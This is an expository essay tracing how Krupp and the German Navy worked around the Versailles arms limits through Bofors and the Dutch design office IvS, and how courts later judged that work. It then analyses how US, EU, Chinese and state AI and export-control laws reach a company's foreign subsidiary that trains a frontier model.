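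The committee considered the foreign holdings, especially the one in Bofors, highly questionable for both foreign policy and defence. Sandler agreed, but he spoke about share ownership and did not mention German officers watching guns fire. The debate therefore contains no evidence that the government knew what Krupp was sending back to the Defence Ministry. Some Swedish officers or officials may still have known of the German officers' visits, which would have been hard to hide from everyone at the works.

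Sweden had good reasons not to damage Bofors. The government set them out when it put an arms control bill before parliament on 25 January 1935 (Kungl. Maj:t 1935). In 1932 Bofors and its explosives subsidiary made 78 percent of the war materiel produced in Sweden, and Bofors accounted for 95 percent of the country's arms exports. Those exports averaged 13.2 million kronor a year from 1927 to 1931 and 20.3 million in 1932 and 1933.

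The committee concluded that this foreign business made Bofors useful to Sweden. Export customers paid for most of the research and trials, and in a war the Swedish forces could use the resulting designs, tools and skilled staff. The committee rejected a state monopoly partly because a state-owned Bofors would probably lose its exports. The head of the naval staff added that steels developed for weapons were thought to be very important to the whole Swedish steel industry. Krupp's steel information may have contributed to that benefit, but the bill does not separate Krupp's contribution from Bofors's own work.

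### How the arrangement ended

Sweden acted against foreign capital in arms firms through two measures, and neither was a complete ban in the form the government proposed. Krupp's designers simplified this when they wrote that a new Swedish law of 1935 had prohibited such capital.

The first was a 1934 law against straw men. According to Löfgren, companies subject to the one-fifth limit had to remove any foreign holdings above it by 1 July 1935, although he thought they might get a very short extension. The law threatened the part of Krupp's holding that was held under a Swedish name, but it would have let Krupp keep a fifth.

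The second was the bill of January 1935, which required arms makers to have a government licence. Except for small-scale production, only Swedish citizens, Swedish-owned partnerships, and Swedish companies with registered shares and the clause from the 1916 law could get one. The government could inspect factories and their books, withdraw a licence if it had reason to, and attach conditions to limit foreign influence. The power to attach conditions mattered because Krupp's influence did not depend on shares alone. Its engineers also had a right of entry, which a licence condition could have removed even though a limit on shareholding would not have affected it.

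The bill met strong opposition. The armed forces' own authorities warned that compulsory licences would create uncertainty and weaken the arms industry. Löfgren wanted to let existing firms carry on without a licence, since their foreign shareholders had acquired their rights lawfully. Sandler replied that this would control only future arms factories. He also said the firm's cooperation was not enough, since the government had been negotiating over the Bofors shares without success despite Bofors's goodwill. A loyal manufacturer, he said, might want to change its share ownership but be unable to because another party was involved. He evidently meant Krupp.

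Time reported that Krupp sold its shares to a Swedish group led by the industrialist Axel Wenner-Gren just before the law passed. The sale probably came after 3 April, when Sandler still described the talks as unsuccessful. Krupp thus gave up its whole holding, not just the part above a fifth. A smaller stake would have brought Krupp little influence and continuing trouble, because the German connection was now public and the government was about to gain power over the firm's licence.

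By the time Sandler spoke, 18 days after Hitler's government openly rejected the treaty's limits, Krupp no longer needed Bofors for its original purpose. Krupp's directors later wrote that they had been "immediately ready" when the government asked for large quantities of arms in 1933, and by 1935 German orders gave their designers more work than Sweden could offer. So Krupp's reluctance to sell may have had more to do with money, or with keeping Schneider out, than with needing a foreign workshop.

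The two firms also cancelled their contract in 1935, and the Krupp staff still at Bofors returned to the artillery design department in Essen, where they could use what they had learned from years of building and firing guns. Bofors kept its knowledge of Krupp's steels and designs after the shares were sold and the licence ended.

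## What the Allies, the host countries and the Nuremberg courts did about it

By September 1933 the Dutch Catholic newspaper *De Tijd* had reported that IvS was designing a submarine for the Soviet Union. According to Warshipsresearch's *Russian engineers studying German submarine designs at The Hague, Netherlands* (2017), a blog post that summarises the article, the newspaper dated the Soviet contract to 12 April 1933. It gave IvS's address as Kneuterdijk 8 in The Hague, where it counted 40 Germans and a few Dutchmen working under a former German naval officer.

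*De Tijd* was worried about communists, not German rearmament. It objected that the Dutch foreign ministry had readily given visas to seven young Soviet engineers, guests of IvS who lodged opposite the royal palace. It also remarked that a yard in Leningrad, not a Dutch one, would build the submarine.

### What outsiders knew

The Dutch government knew something of the German connection from the start, since it had refused to register the company under its German managers. By 1933 the Dutch navy may have been a customer. *De Tijd* reported that IvS was designing a light cruiser for it, which the blog identifies as *De Ruyter*. Lemmers writes in *The Pillars of Dutch Naval Shipbuilding after 1945* (2015) that the navy's own engineers developed its core designs, so IvS perhaps worked out the details. It is unclear whether any Dutch official knew that the German Navy had owned 28 percent of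 IvS since 1925.

In the United States, a Senate committee under Gerald Nye held hearings on the arms trade in September 1934. A press telegram from Washington in Papers Past's *Astounding Admissions* mentions documents alleging that German firms had set up munitions companies in the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and other small countries, supposedly so that Germany could secretly remain a submarine power.

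The telegram does not name IvS or give the source of the allegation. But the committee was then going through the letters of the Electric Boat Company, an American submarine builder. The company had agreements with Vickers and with leading shipbuilders in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and several other countries. Like IvS, it sold submarines to foreign navies, so its managers had good reason to find out who was behind a new competitor.

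The hearings put no pressure on Germany. The United States had not ratified the treaty, and the senators were mainly interested in American companies. The Nye Committee (1936) accused some munitions firms of opposing arms limits and of violating them "whenever established", but by then the limits on the German Navy had lapsed.

It is less certain how much the British, French and American naval staffs knew. They could have learned the outline with little spying, because German crews had delivered the Turkish submarines from Rotterdam and a deputy had told the Reichstag about the work in Spain. The navy hid its funding far better by sending it through Mentor Bilanz. An attaché could have reported a German-run design office fairly easily, but he would have struggled to prove that the German government was paying for its work. The government's funding was the more important fact because the treaty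 bound the German state.

The German Navy still expected questions. In September 1933 it had a list of 30 points on which it exceeded the treaty's limits or planned to, with comments for Germany's representative at the Disarmament Conference. The comment on one item, apparently submarine parts, was "Difficult to detect. If necessary can be denied." The International Military Tribunal (1948), which tried the main German war criminals at Nuremberg, printed this in the record of Admiral Raeder's testimony. The comment suggests that the navy thought foreign governments could suspect this work but not prove it.

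Raeder also told the court about a remark by Fenshow, a British officer who was chief of staff to Admiral Charlton, the head of the naval control commission. When the commission left Kiel in 1925, Fenshow supposedly told the Germans, "You did not say a single word of truth," but said they had presented their information so skilfully that the inspectors could accept it, and he was grateful for that.

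Raeder gave this account as a defendant 21 years later, to show that the inspectors had thought the navy's violations trivial. He did not say whether he had heard the remark himself. The date is also doubtful, since the commission dissolved in September 1924. Fenshow's main interest was guns, so even an accurate quotation would not show that he knew about submarine design. But the IvS designers were working in Kiel at the time, and an inspector with Fenshow's attitude would not have looked very hard for them.

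### Why nobody stopped the work

Inspectors could be effective when they had access and wanted to use it. A team led by a British colonel, Leverett, reached Krupp's works in Essen on 29 May 1920. In the history that prosecutors read at the Krupp trial, the firm's gun designers later complained of hostile French officers and a "widespread network of spies and denunciators". Krupp had to dismiss a senior works official who had switched the number on a gun barrel to save it from destruction. The designers claimed that the firm could not depart from the rules even slightly (Nuremberg Trials Project).

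That claim cannot be quite right, since the designers also boasted of their secret 1922 agreement with the army. But they had no wish to flatter the Allies, and their complaint suggests that informers and regular visits made it hard to keep forbidden guns and machines. Drawings and experienced staff were easier to keep. Even after the inspectors signed their final report on 16 March 1926 and left Essen, Krupp feared informers, because exposure could have closed its works.

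No inspector had such powers in The Hague, Turku or Cádiz, or at Bofors. The Allies could have asked the host governments to stop the work, or pressed Berlin to make the German yards sell their shares in IvS, but they do not seem to have seriously tried either. The host governments had not promised to keep Germany disarmed, and each gained something from the arrangement.

| Host | What it gained | What happened to the German work |
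|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Submarine orders for a Rotterdam yard; design work, probably including a cruiser for its own navy | The German Navy gave up its IvS shares in 1934–35 |
| Finland | A submarine force built largely at home; first option on CV 707 | Finland took over CV 707 in 1936 |
| Spain | Work for the Cádiz yard; the chance to buy a modern submarine | The Republic did not want E-1, which went to Turkey in 1935 |
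| Sweden | Krupp's knowledge of gun steel; export contracts for Bofors | New ownership rules helped push Krupp out in 1935 |

Only Sweden changed its law to push out a German owner, and it did so after Bofors had benefited from the relationship for over a decade.

The Dutch shipyards badly needed orders. Parliament had scrapped the navy's building programme in 1923, because pacifist feeling was strong and the treasury was short of money. The navy had no new fleet plan until 1930, by which time the Depression had reached the yards. Fijenoord in Rotterdam, one of the navy's traditional suppliers, therefore received the Turkish order of 1925 when there was little naval work at home.

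In 1935 the main Dutch yards and an engineering firm merged their design sections into a company called Nevesbu, to save money without losing their designers. Nevesbu also looked for foreign naval orders. The German yards had founded IvS for much the same reasons, so Dutch builders may have regarded IvS as an ordinary answer to a shortage of work, and later as a rival.

The Dutch navy had its own reason to leave German firms alone, since it would have lost some of its suppliers under a strict Dutch policy against hidden German arms work. It bought its guns abroad, from Krupp since the 1880s and from Bofors after the First World War. One apparently Dutch gun supplier that Lemmers mentions, the Hollandsche Industrie Maatschappij, was a front company that the German arms maker Rheinmetall used to evade the treaty.

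Dutch neutrality probably mattered too. Lemmers describes the Netherlands as a country between Britain, France and Germany that relied on each of them to keep the others out. Enforcing the Allies' treaty would have offended Germany, while openly welcoming a German naval office could have offended Britain and France. The government avoided both quarrels by turning away the German managers and then registering the company under a Dutch lawyer's name, though it may not have planned this.

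By the early 1930s the Allies were discussing how to relax the limits on Germany. Raeder testified that British delegates had repeatedly favoured gradually restoring Germany's equal rights, and that British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald's disarmament plan had raised German hopes. He was explaining why he had prepared the arms industry for expansion, so he may have exaggerated how much the British had offered, although Britain's next step fits his account.

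### The naval agreement of June 1935

On 18 June 1935, Britain and Germany agreed to limit the German navy to 35 percent of British tonnage. The limit was supposed to be permanent, and it applied to each class of warship separately, except for submarines. Their limit was 45 percent, which Germany could exceed after giving Britain notice and discussing the matter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. Britain had no veto. Raeder testified that Germany applied in 1938 to build submarines up to 100 percent of British tonnage, and that the British Admiralty agreed after a friendly discussion in the last days of the year.

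Britain wanted to replace a limit that Germany was plainly ignoring with one it might keep. The existing system of naval treaties was also breaking down. Japan was leaving it, and Germany had openly begun to rearm in March. The U.S. State Department describes the German agreement as the first of several by which Britain tried to bring European navies into the system. Britain later signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union and Poland.

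The German Navy commissioned its first new submarine 11 days after the agreement. That submarine was therefore nearly finished when Britain accepted German submarines, and it is unclear whether the British negotiators knew how many more were on the way. Hitler had ordered Raeder in June 1934 to keep the building of submarines and oversized warships secret, according to the Nuremberg judgment in PHDN. Raeder said the reason was that Britain was especially sensitive about submarines and Hitler wanted nothing to embarrass the coming negotiations.

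Germany also broke the new rules. Under a further agreement in 1937, Britain and Germany had to give each other full details of their building programmes at least four months in advance. The judges found that Germany had understated the size of its large warships by 20 percent. They also quoted two German naval historians, Assmann and Gladisch, who thought Germany had kept to the limits least in submarine construction. Raeder denied this. Hitler ended the 1935 agreement on 28 April 1939.

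The agreement bound only Britain and Germany, and it did not legalize what the German Navy and shipyards had done since 1922. But it made any British complaint about that work rather pointless, and no court examined the work's legality until after the war.

### Whether the work broke the treaty

The strongest sign that Krupp considered IvS unlawful is a memorandum it wrote shortly before IvS was founded. According to the Nuremberg prosecutors, the memorandum showed that Krupp was keeping its link to IvS secret to hide "the obvious breach of Articles 168, 170 and 179". The prosecutors were summarising here, so "obvious" may be their word. The list is odd because it omits Articles 190 and 191, which covered building and acquiring submarines.

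Article 168 fits the IvS office in Kiel well but not the later one in The Hague. Article 170, which banned making arms for export, fits less well because IvS exported drawings, which are not obviously arms. Germaniawerft did supply the diesel engine for Finland's *Saukko*, which could count as exporting war material, although diesel engines also had many peaceful uses. Article 179, on instructing foreign navies, could cover the advisers who went out with the submarines but not the draughtsmen.

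Krupp's secrecy does not by itself prove a breach, because a firm may also hide lawful work that would embarrass it or its government. Raeder gave two such reasons for the navy's secrecy, the talks with Britain and attacks from politicians at home. The talks can explain only the last years before 1935. The political attacks are a more plausible reason for the late 1920s, after the Lohmann scandal, but neither reason explains why Krupp insisted on strict secrecy in 1922.

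The treaty's wording gives little support to the Allies' view that Article 191's ban on building submarines also covered designing them. Article 168 names design explicitly, so the drafters could have done the same in Article 191. Even if building included designing, Article 191 applied only "in Germany". The drafters kept those words when they revised the article, changing "construction and acquisition" in the draft of 7 May 1919 to "construction or acquisition" in the final text.

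The prosecutors at the Krupp trial did not address this difficulty. They told the judges that Article 191 forbade the construction or acquisition of submarines "by Germany", which would have made the ban much broader. They would have done better to rely on Article 190, which does apply to Germany without a geographical limit.

In a legal opinion of January 1927, the Defence Ministry called the treaty "binding on all members of the Reich at home". It had thus already rejected another possible defence, that a treaty binds only states and so Krupp's directors and the navy's officers had no duty to obey it. A few weeks later the ministry's armaments office also called the treaty valid German law in a memorandum, and in July the Reichstag passed a separate law on war material. The treaty even ranked above the German constitution, because under Article 178 the constitution did not affect the treaty's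 provisions.

This opinion makes it hard to believe that senior officials after 1927 thought they were free to ignore the treaty. It covered Krupp's directors in Essen and the naval staff in Berlin, though the words "at home" may have left out an engineer living in The Hague. But it could not widen the treaty's bans. If no article forbade a German yard to own shares in a Dutch design company, the treaty did not make that illegal under German law either. Only ministers risked the trial that the lawyers warned of, and only if the Reichstag brought charges. That was unlikely, because the Reichstag had helped to play down the Lohmann affair.

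Raeder argued in May 1946 that the treaty had banned only building submarines in Germany, so German designers could lawfully help Finnish engineers plan theirs. When the British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, pressed him about breaches of the treaty, Raeder's counsel, Walter Siemers, objected that the meaning of Article 191 was a question for lawyers, not a witness. Because Raeder had commanded the German Navy, the presiding judge let him answer (Nuremberg Trials Project).

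Raeder's reading of Article 191 is sound for design work on foreign orders. A designer in The Hague working on a submarine that Finland had ordered and would keep did not break the express terms of any article. But the German Navy also paid for CV 707, a submarine that no foreign navy had ordered, and sent Germans to test it. Article 190 applied to Germany wherever it built, and a government can construct a ship through a company it pays. The best reply is that IvS ordered the boat in its own name, as a commercial prototype, and that Finland eventually bought it. Whether that reply succeeds depends on whether IvS counts as a separate Dutch company or as an agent of the German state. The navy's money makes the second view more convincing for CV 707 than for the Turkish boats, which Turkey had ordered.

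The argument also fails for the parts of Germany's own submarines. Siemers promised to prove later that making these parts had not violated the treaty. But Raeder admitted that the navy had also imported foreign-made parts and assembled them. Importing them violated Article 170, and assembling a submarine in a German yard is surely construction in Germany. Hitler's proclamation in March did not release Germany from these duties, because one party cannot cancel a treaty by announcing that it will no longer obey it.

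Going by the treaty's wording alone, the design work was probably unlawful while IvS was in Kiel and probably lawful after it moved to The Hague. The German government's part was harder to defend, because it paid IvS from 1925 and later sent its own people to sea in the boats.

### What the courts decided

Maxwell Fyfe accused Raeder and the navy of deliberately deceiving the other parties to Germany's treaties for 20 years. Raeder replied that the violations had not been cold-blooded and were meant to defend the country better than the treaty allowed. In the passage of the judgment reproduced by PHDN, the judges recorded that he admitted the navy had violated the treaty, called this "a matter of honor for every man" and insisted that most of the violations were minor. He thus defended the foreign design work as lawful but accepted that other work was not.

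The tribunal convicted Raeder in 1946 of conspiring to wage aggressive war, of planning and waging it, and of war crimes, and sentenced him to life imprisonment. Its findings concerned much larger matters than IvS, including his part in the invasion of Norway, with evasion of the Versailles limits as part of the background.

The judges also considered the treaty separately, in a chapter reprinted in the International Military Tribunal's *Trial of German Major War Criminals*. They wrote that there was "no doubt" that Germany had acted contrary to the provisions the prosecution relied on, including the disarmament clauses in Part V. But they formally declared only the first five of the prosecution's six listed breaches proved, those concerning the Rhineland, Austria, Memel, Danzig and the Czech lands. They made no formal finding on the sixth, the repudiation of the disarmament clauses in about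 March 1935.

Even a finding on the sixth breach would have covered only Germany's open rejection of the limits, not the earlier secret work. The judges saw no need to go into more detail because they had already found that some defendants had planned and waged aggressive wars. They therefore never decided whether German designers could lawfully work on submarines in the Netherlands.

The tribunal rejected the argument that international law punishes only states. The judges wrote that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities," but they were speaking of aggressive war and war crimes. The judgment does not make it an international crime for a private engineer or shipyard to help a government evade a limit on its weapons.

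The Krupp case addressed the question more directly. An American tribunal tried Gustav Krupp's son Alfried and eleven other Krupp officials in 1947 and 1948. Gustav was too ill to stand trial. The first count of the indictment, summarised in *The Krupp Trial*, charged the defendants with helping to prepare and wage aggressive wars. It also alleged that Krupp had systematically evaded the treaty to be ready to arm Germany without losing time or experience. The fourth count charged them with conspiracy.

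On 12 March 1948, after the prosecution had finished presenting its evidence, the defence asked for an acquittal on both counts. The judges agreed on 5 April, ruling in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Order of the Tribunal Acquitting the Defendants* (1948) that the evidence did not establish a case to answer against any defendant. The prosecution asked them to reconsider, and they refused on 24 June.

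The judges' reasons had little to do with the meaning of the treaty. The indictment listed particular invasions and wars, from Austria in March 1938 to the United States in December 1941, so the prosecution had to connect each defendant to these. The judges also refused to treat the firm's long preparations as a "Krupp conspiracy" separate from the Nazi one (Mazal Library).

Anderson (1948), in *Concurring Opinion of Presiding Judge Anderson*, stressed that the defendants were private citizens working for a company that made arms and other goods for profit. His colleague Wilkins (1948), in *Special Concurring Opinion of Judge Wilkins*, took a harsher view of the firm. He held that to be convicted, a defendant must have played a substantial part in building up a country's power to wage war, knowing that its leaders would use that power for aggression.

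Wilkins thought Krupp had set its basic policy just after the First World War and that this policy had greatly helped Hitler. But none of the defendants had been senior enough to answer for what the firm did before about 1937. He was convinced that they knew of the policy by the time they reached top positions, and he acquitted them on what he called "a very slight doubt" (Mazal Library). Under a broader theory of conspiracy, he wrote, people who knowingly joined the plan later would have shared responsibility for what came before. The court would then have had to examine what Gustav Krupp intended.

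These remarks are weaker evidence against the firm than they sound. The judges acquitted the defendants on the two counts before the defence had presented its evidence on them, as Wilkins's opinion acknowledges, so they had heard only the prosecution's account of IvS and Bofors. Gustav Krupp, the man best able to give the firm's account, could not testify.

The court convicted eleven of the twelve defendants of using forced labour under inhuman conditions, and six, including Alfried Krupp, of plundering occupied countries. Krupp received the longest sentence, twelve years, and the shortest was nearly three. The court acquitted the twelfth defendant, Karl Pfirsch, on every charge. He had travelled to Sweden for Krupp's arrangement with Bofors.

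## Which AI laws reach a company's foreign subsidiaries

The arms clauses of the Treaty of Versailles had no rule about company ownership, so a German shipyard could hold shares in a Dutch submarine design company without breaking their express terms. Some of the laws that apply to AI in December 2026 do have such a rule. American controls on advanced chips apply according to who owns a company, whatever country it is in. The EU's AI Act instead covers anyone who puts a model on the European market. The safety laws of California and Illinois are much less clear about work abroad.

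Suppose a California company owns all the shares in a subsidiary in a country outside the United States, the EU and China. The subsidiary trains a model on computers there, and only its own staff use the model. The training takes more than 10^26 operations, and the group earns over $500 million a year. Without these last two assumptions, the main duties in the American state laws would not arise.

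### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer is large if it "together with its affiliates" had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer.

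These words cover the subsidiary, because it trained the model and its parent's revenue counts towards its size. DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the definitions, unlike New York's law, don't require a connection with California. A court is unlikely to apply the statute that literally, because it would then cover even a company in Seoul with no Californian owner, staff or customers. California's Supreme Court presumes that a state statute does not apply to acts outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. It relied on this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) when it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime worked in other states.

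The state has a better case against the parent. If managers in California planned the training run, paid for it and told the subsidiary to begin, the parent arguably "initiated the training". But a frontier developer must also be the person who "has used, or intends to use" the computing power, and the parent could argue that the subsidiary used it.

If the parent trains frontier models at home, its framework must cover its own frontier models, but it is unclear whether these include a subsidiary's models. The provisions on frameworks and reports do not mention affiliates, which suggests that the legislature meant to count affiliates' revenue together with the parent's, but not necessarily their models.

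Keeping the model inside the company would not by itself avoid the law. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The developer would avoid only the public transparency report, which is due when it "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. The statute does not define a third party, so it is uncertain whether a parent counts as one when it uses its subsidiary's model.

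New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's definitions, but it adds a territorial rule. Section 1425 of the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) confines the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *The RAISE Act* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The subsidiary's model is outside the act as long as nobody in New York works on it or uses it. The act sets no minimum for "in part", which could make this exemption fragile. If one engineer in Manhattan wrote some of the training code, the state could argue that the company had partly developed the model there.

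Illinois falls between the two. Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" without filing a disclosure statement. That limit appears only in the section on the statement, not in the section that requires a framework and a yearly independent audit, both from 2028.

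A lawyer could argue from this contrast that the legislature meant the framework and audit duties to apply more widely, but the argument is rather strained. Illinois courts also presume that statutes do not apply outside the state, and neither company in the example is from Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the law as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. That reading is sensible for a public chatbot, but it would exclude a developer whose only frontier model stays inside a foreign laboratory.

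The New York and Illinois laws define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so a regulator could treat a parent and subsidiary that train a model together as one developer. California's definitions have no such wording.

### The EU AI Act

The EU relies mainly on a market-access rule. Under Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, whether "established or located within the Union or in a third country". "Placing on the market" means "the first making available" of a model on the Union market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act, but an unofficial copy headed with that law's name, *Article 2*, has the same wording on these points.

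The subsidiary in the example has made nothing available in Europe, so this rule does not cover it. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, supports that result. It says the duties begin once a provider places a model on the market, and it excludes models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping.

Legal scholars disagree about how far internal use escapes the act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers two ways the act might cover it. A company might build its model into an internal AI system that the act does cover. Or a court might read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a provider's use of a model in its own business. That reading stretches the ordinary meaning of a market. Even if a European court accepted it, the act would cover only use on the Union market, and the subsidiary's staff work elsewhere.

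The company is more exposed under Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and users in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If the subsidiary built its model into a tool for ranking job applicants and sent the rankings to an office in Munich, that provision could apply. The subsidiary would then have the duties attached to that kind of system, which are heavy for recruitment tools and light for many others. The provision covers AI systems, meaning complete tools, but not the underlying models. The act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, which should exclude a report that reaches Munich by accident.

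### American chip controls

The United States restricts the chips needed to train AI much more than the training itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries or customers. It rewrote these rules on 19 November 2026.

American rules can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, they apply to a chip made in Taiwan if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule keeps this provision's worldwide scope for advanced computing. The subsidiary's computers would therefore almost certainly fall under American rules, wherever it bought them.

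Whether the shipment needs a licence depends on the host state. Exporters need one for several groups of countries, including those under an American arms embargo, and now for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For these five countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips going to a firm if it or its "ultimate parent company" is headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. The laboratory in the example could therefore receive chips in Singapore without a licence. A shipment to the United Arab Emirates, which belongs to one of the older restricted groups, would need a licence unless another exception applied.

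For Chinese groups, the same headquarters test imposes a restriction instead of lifting one. BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Because the rule is based on ownership, it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Portugal, even though the subsidiary is Portuguese in company law.

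Such a subsidiary could still rent computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule closes much of this gap by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use its chips to provide significant computing power to a Chinese-headquartered group. BIS's stated aim in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

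Data centres that already served such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also applies when a data centre later changes customers, so an operator cannot avoid it by buying chips for a Brazilian client and then renting them to a Chinese one.

A separate ownership rule is on hold. In September 2025 the "Affiliates Rule" of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended restrictions on blacklisted foreign firms to companies at least half owned by those firms. Before that, a separately incorporated subsidiary did not automatically share its parent's listing. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027. On the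 day this extension took effect, China extended its own suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, also for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), so either rule could return in January.

The suspension does not affect the headquarters test, which requires a Chinese company's subsidiary to have a licence for advanced chips even if its parent is not on any blacklist.

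### American citizens, companies and investors

American export law also has a nationality rule. Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations limits the support a "US person" may give to certain foreign activities, even if no American goods are involved. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under American law, "including foreign branches". A branch, unlike a subsidiary, is part of the company that opens it, so the rule would cover a foreign branch of the California company but not its foreign subsidiary. It would still cover American employees of the subsidiary as individuals.

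The rule covers particular activities, mainly work on weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence, and advanced chip production in China and some other countries. It does not cover the example, because training a general-purpose model for internal use is not one of these activities. In May 2025 BIS warned that US persons might need a licence before helping to train a model for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, if they knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because an engineer may help train one without knowing who will use it.

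The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, bar Americans from some investments in AI, chip and quantum companies linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and require notice of others. The rules do not cover the California company's investment in its own laboratory, because neither the laboratory nor its owner is Chinese.

These rules still govern what the laboratory does with its own money. A US person that owns more than half of a foreign company must "take all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" that company from making an investment forbidden to the parent. If the subsidiary tried to buy shares in a Chinese AI developer, the California parent would have to stop it. The duty falls on the parent, which American courts have power over. Congress wrote the investment programme into law in December 2025 and told Treasury to write new regulations,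 so the programme's details may change.

### China's controls on exporting technology

China's main rule depends on where technology comes from. Its 2001 regulations on technology trade cover transfers out of China through "trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation", so a transfer from a Chinese parent to its foreign subsidiary can count as an export. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added several AI technologies that need a licence, including personalised recommendation and interactive interfaces.

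The California company's subsidiary is outside this regime unless it uses technology from China. That could happen if the parent also had a research office in Beijing that sent training methods or code to the laboratory. Officials would then have to decide whether a catalogue entry covered the material. The entry on interactive interfaces mentions understanding a user's speech, which might include a chatbot, but the entry predates recent large language models.

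China's Export Control Law of 2020 may also apply to people based on their nationality. It covers shipments of controlled items out of China, and also cases where Chinese citizens or organisations supply such items to foreign ones. It is unclear how far this applies to a Chinese engineer already working abroad who shares only what she has learned there.

### Changing one fact at a time

In the table, each column after the second changes only one fact in the example. The New York and Illinois entries assume that both laws are in force.

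| Law | Original example | Sold in the EU | 49 percent owned | Weights copied from California | Chinese parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Arguable through the parent | Adds a transparency report if the law applies | Weaker case | Applies to the parent | Doubtful |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No, unless also offered in New York | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
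| EU AI Act | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| US chip controls | Depends on host state | No change | Exemption for US parents uncertain | No change | Licence needed in any country |
| US-person controls | No | No | No | No | Only US persons, for listed uses |
| US outbound investment | No | No | No | No | Restricts American investors |
| China's technology controls | No | No | No | No | Yes, if listed technology leaves China |

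White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) explains that the AI Act covers a model supplied in the EU, whether or not customers pay for it. The parent and subsidiary would have to settle which of them is the provider. The act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If the California parent sold the model under its own brand, it would probably be the provider even though the subsidiary trained it.

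A provider outside the European Union must appoint a representative inside it before selling a general-purpose model there, which gives regulators someone to contact. According to Freshfields, a European reseller would not have an importer's duties for the model alone, because those duties apply only to AI systems. California's SB 53 defines deployment without any geographical limit, so a developer that the law already covers would owe a transparency report even for a model sold only in Europe.

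If the California company owns only 49 percent of the laboratory, the effect depends on whether a law tests for control or for a fixed share. SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts define affiliates by control, and a 49 percent shareholder may have control if the other shares are widely scattered or if it can appoint most directors. If the California company has no control, its revenue no longer counts toward the laboratory's total. That total might then fall below $500 million, and the laboratory would have no duty to write a framework or report on internal use.

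The outbound investment rules rely more on a fixed ownership limit. At 49 percent of the votes, the California company would usually no longer have to stop the laboratory's Chinese investments, although a separate provision bars US persons with authority at a foreign company from knowingly directing a forbidden deal. The suspended Affiliates Rule also has a fixed limit, and a company 49 percent owned by blacklisted firms would fall just outside it.

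The laboratory loses its chip exemption in Singapore and the other four countries if it no longer has an American "ultimate parent". A 51 percent Chinese owner would make this worse, because the laboratory would probably count as Chinese. The new rule requires chip exporters and data centres to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, so a minority Chinese holding will at least prompt questions.

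If a parent company trains a model in California and sends a copy of the weights to its foreign subsidiary, SB 53 clearly applies to the parent, because it did the training in the state. The parent's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", but the law does not stop the parent from authorising a transfer to the subsidiary.

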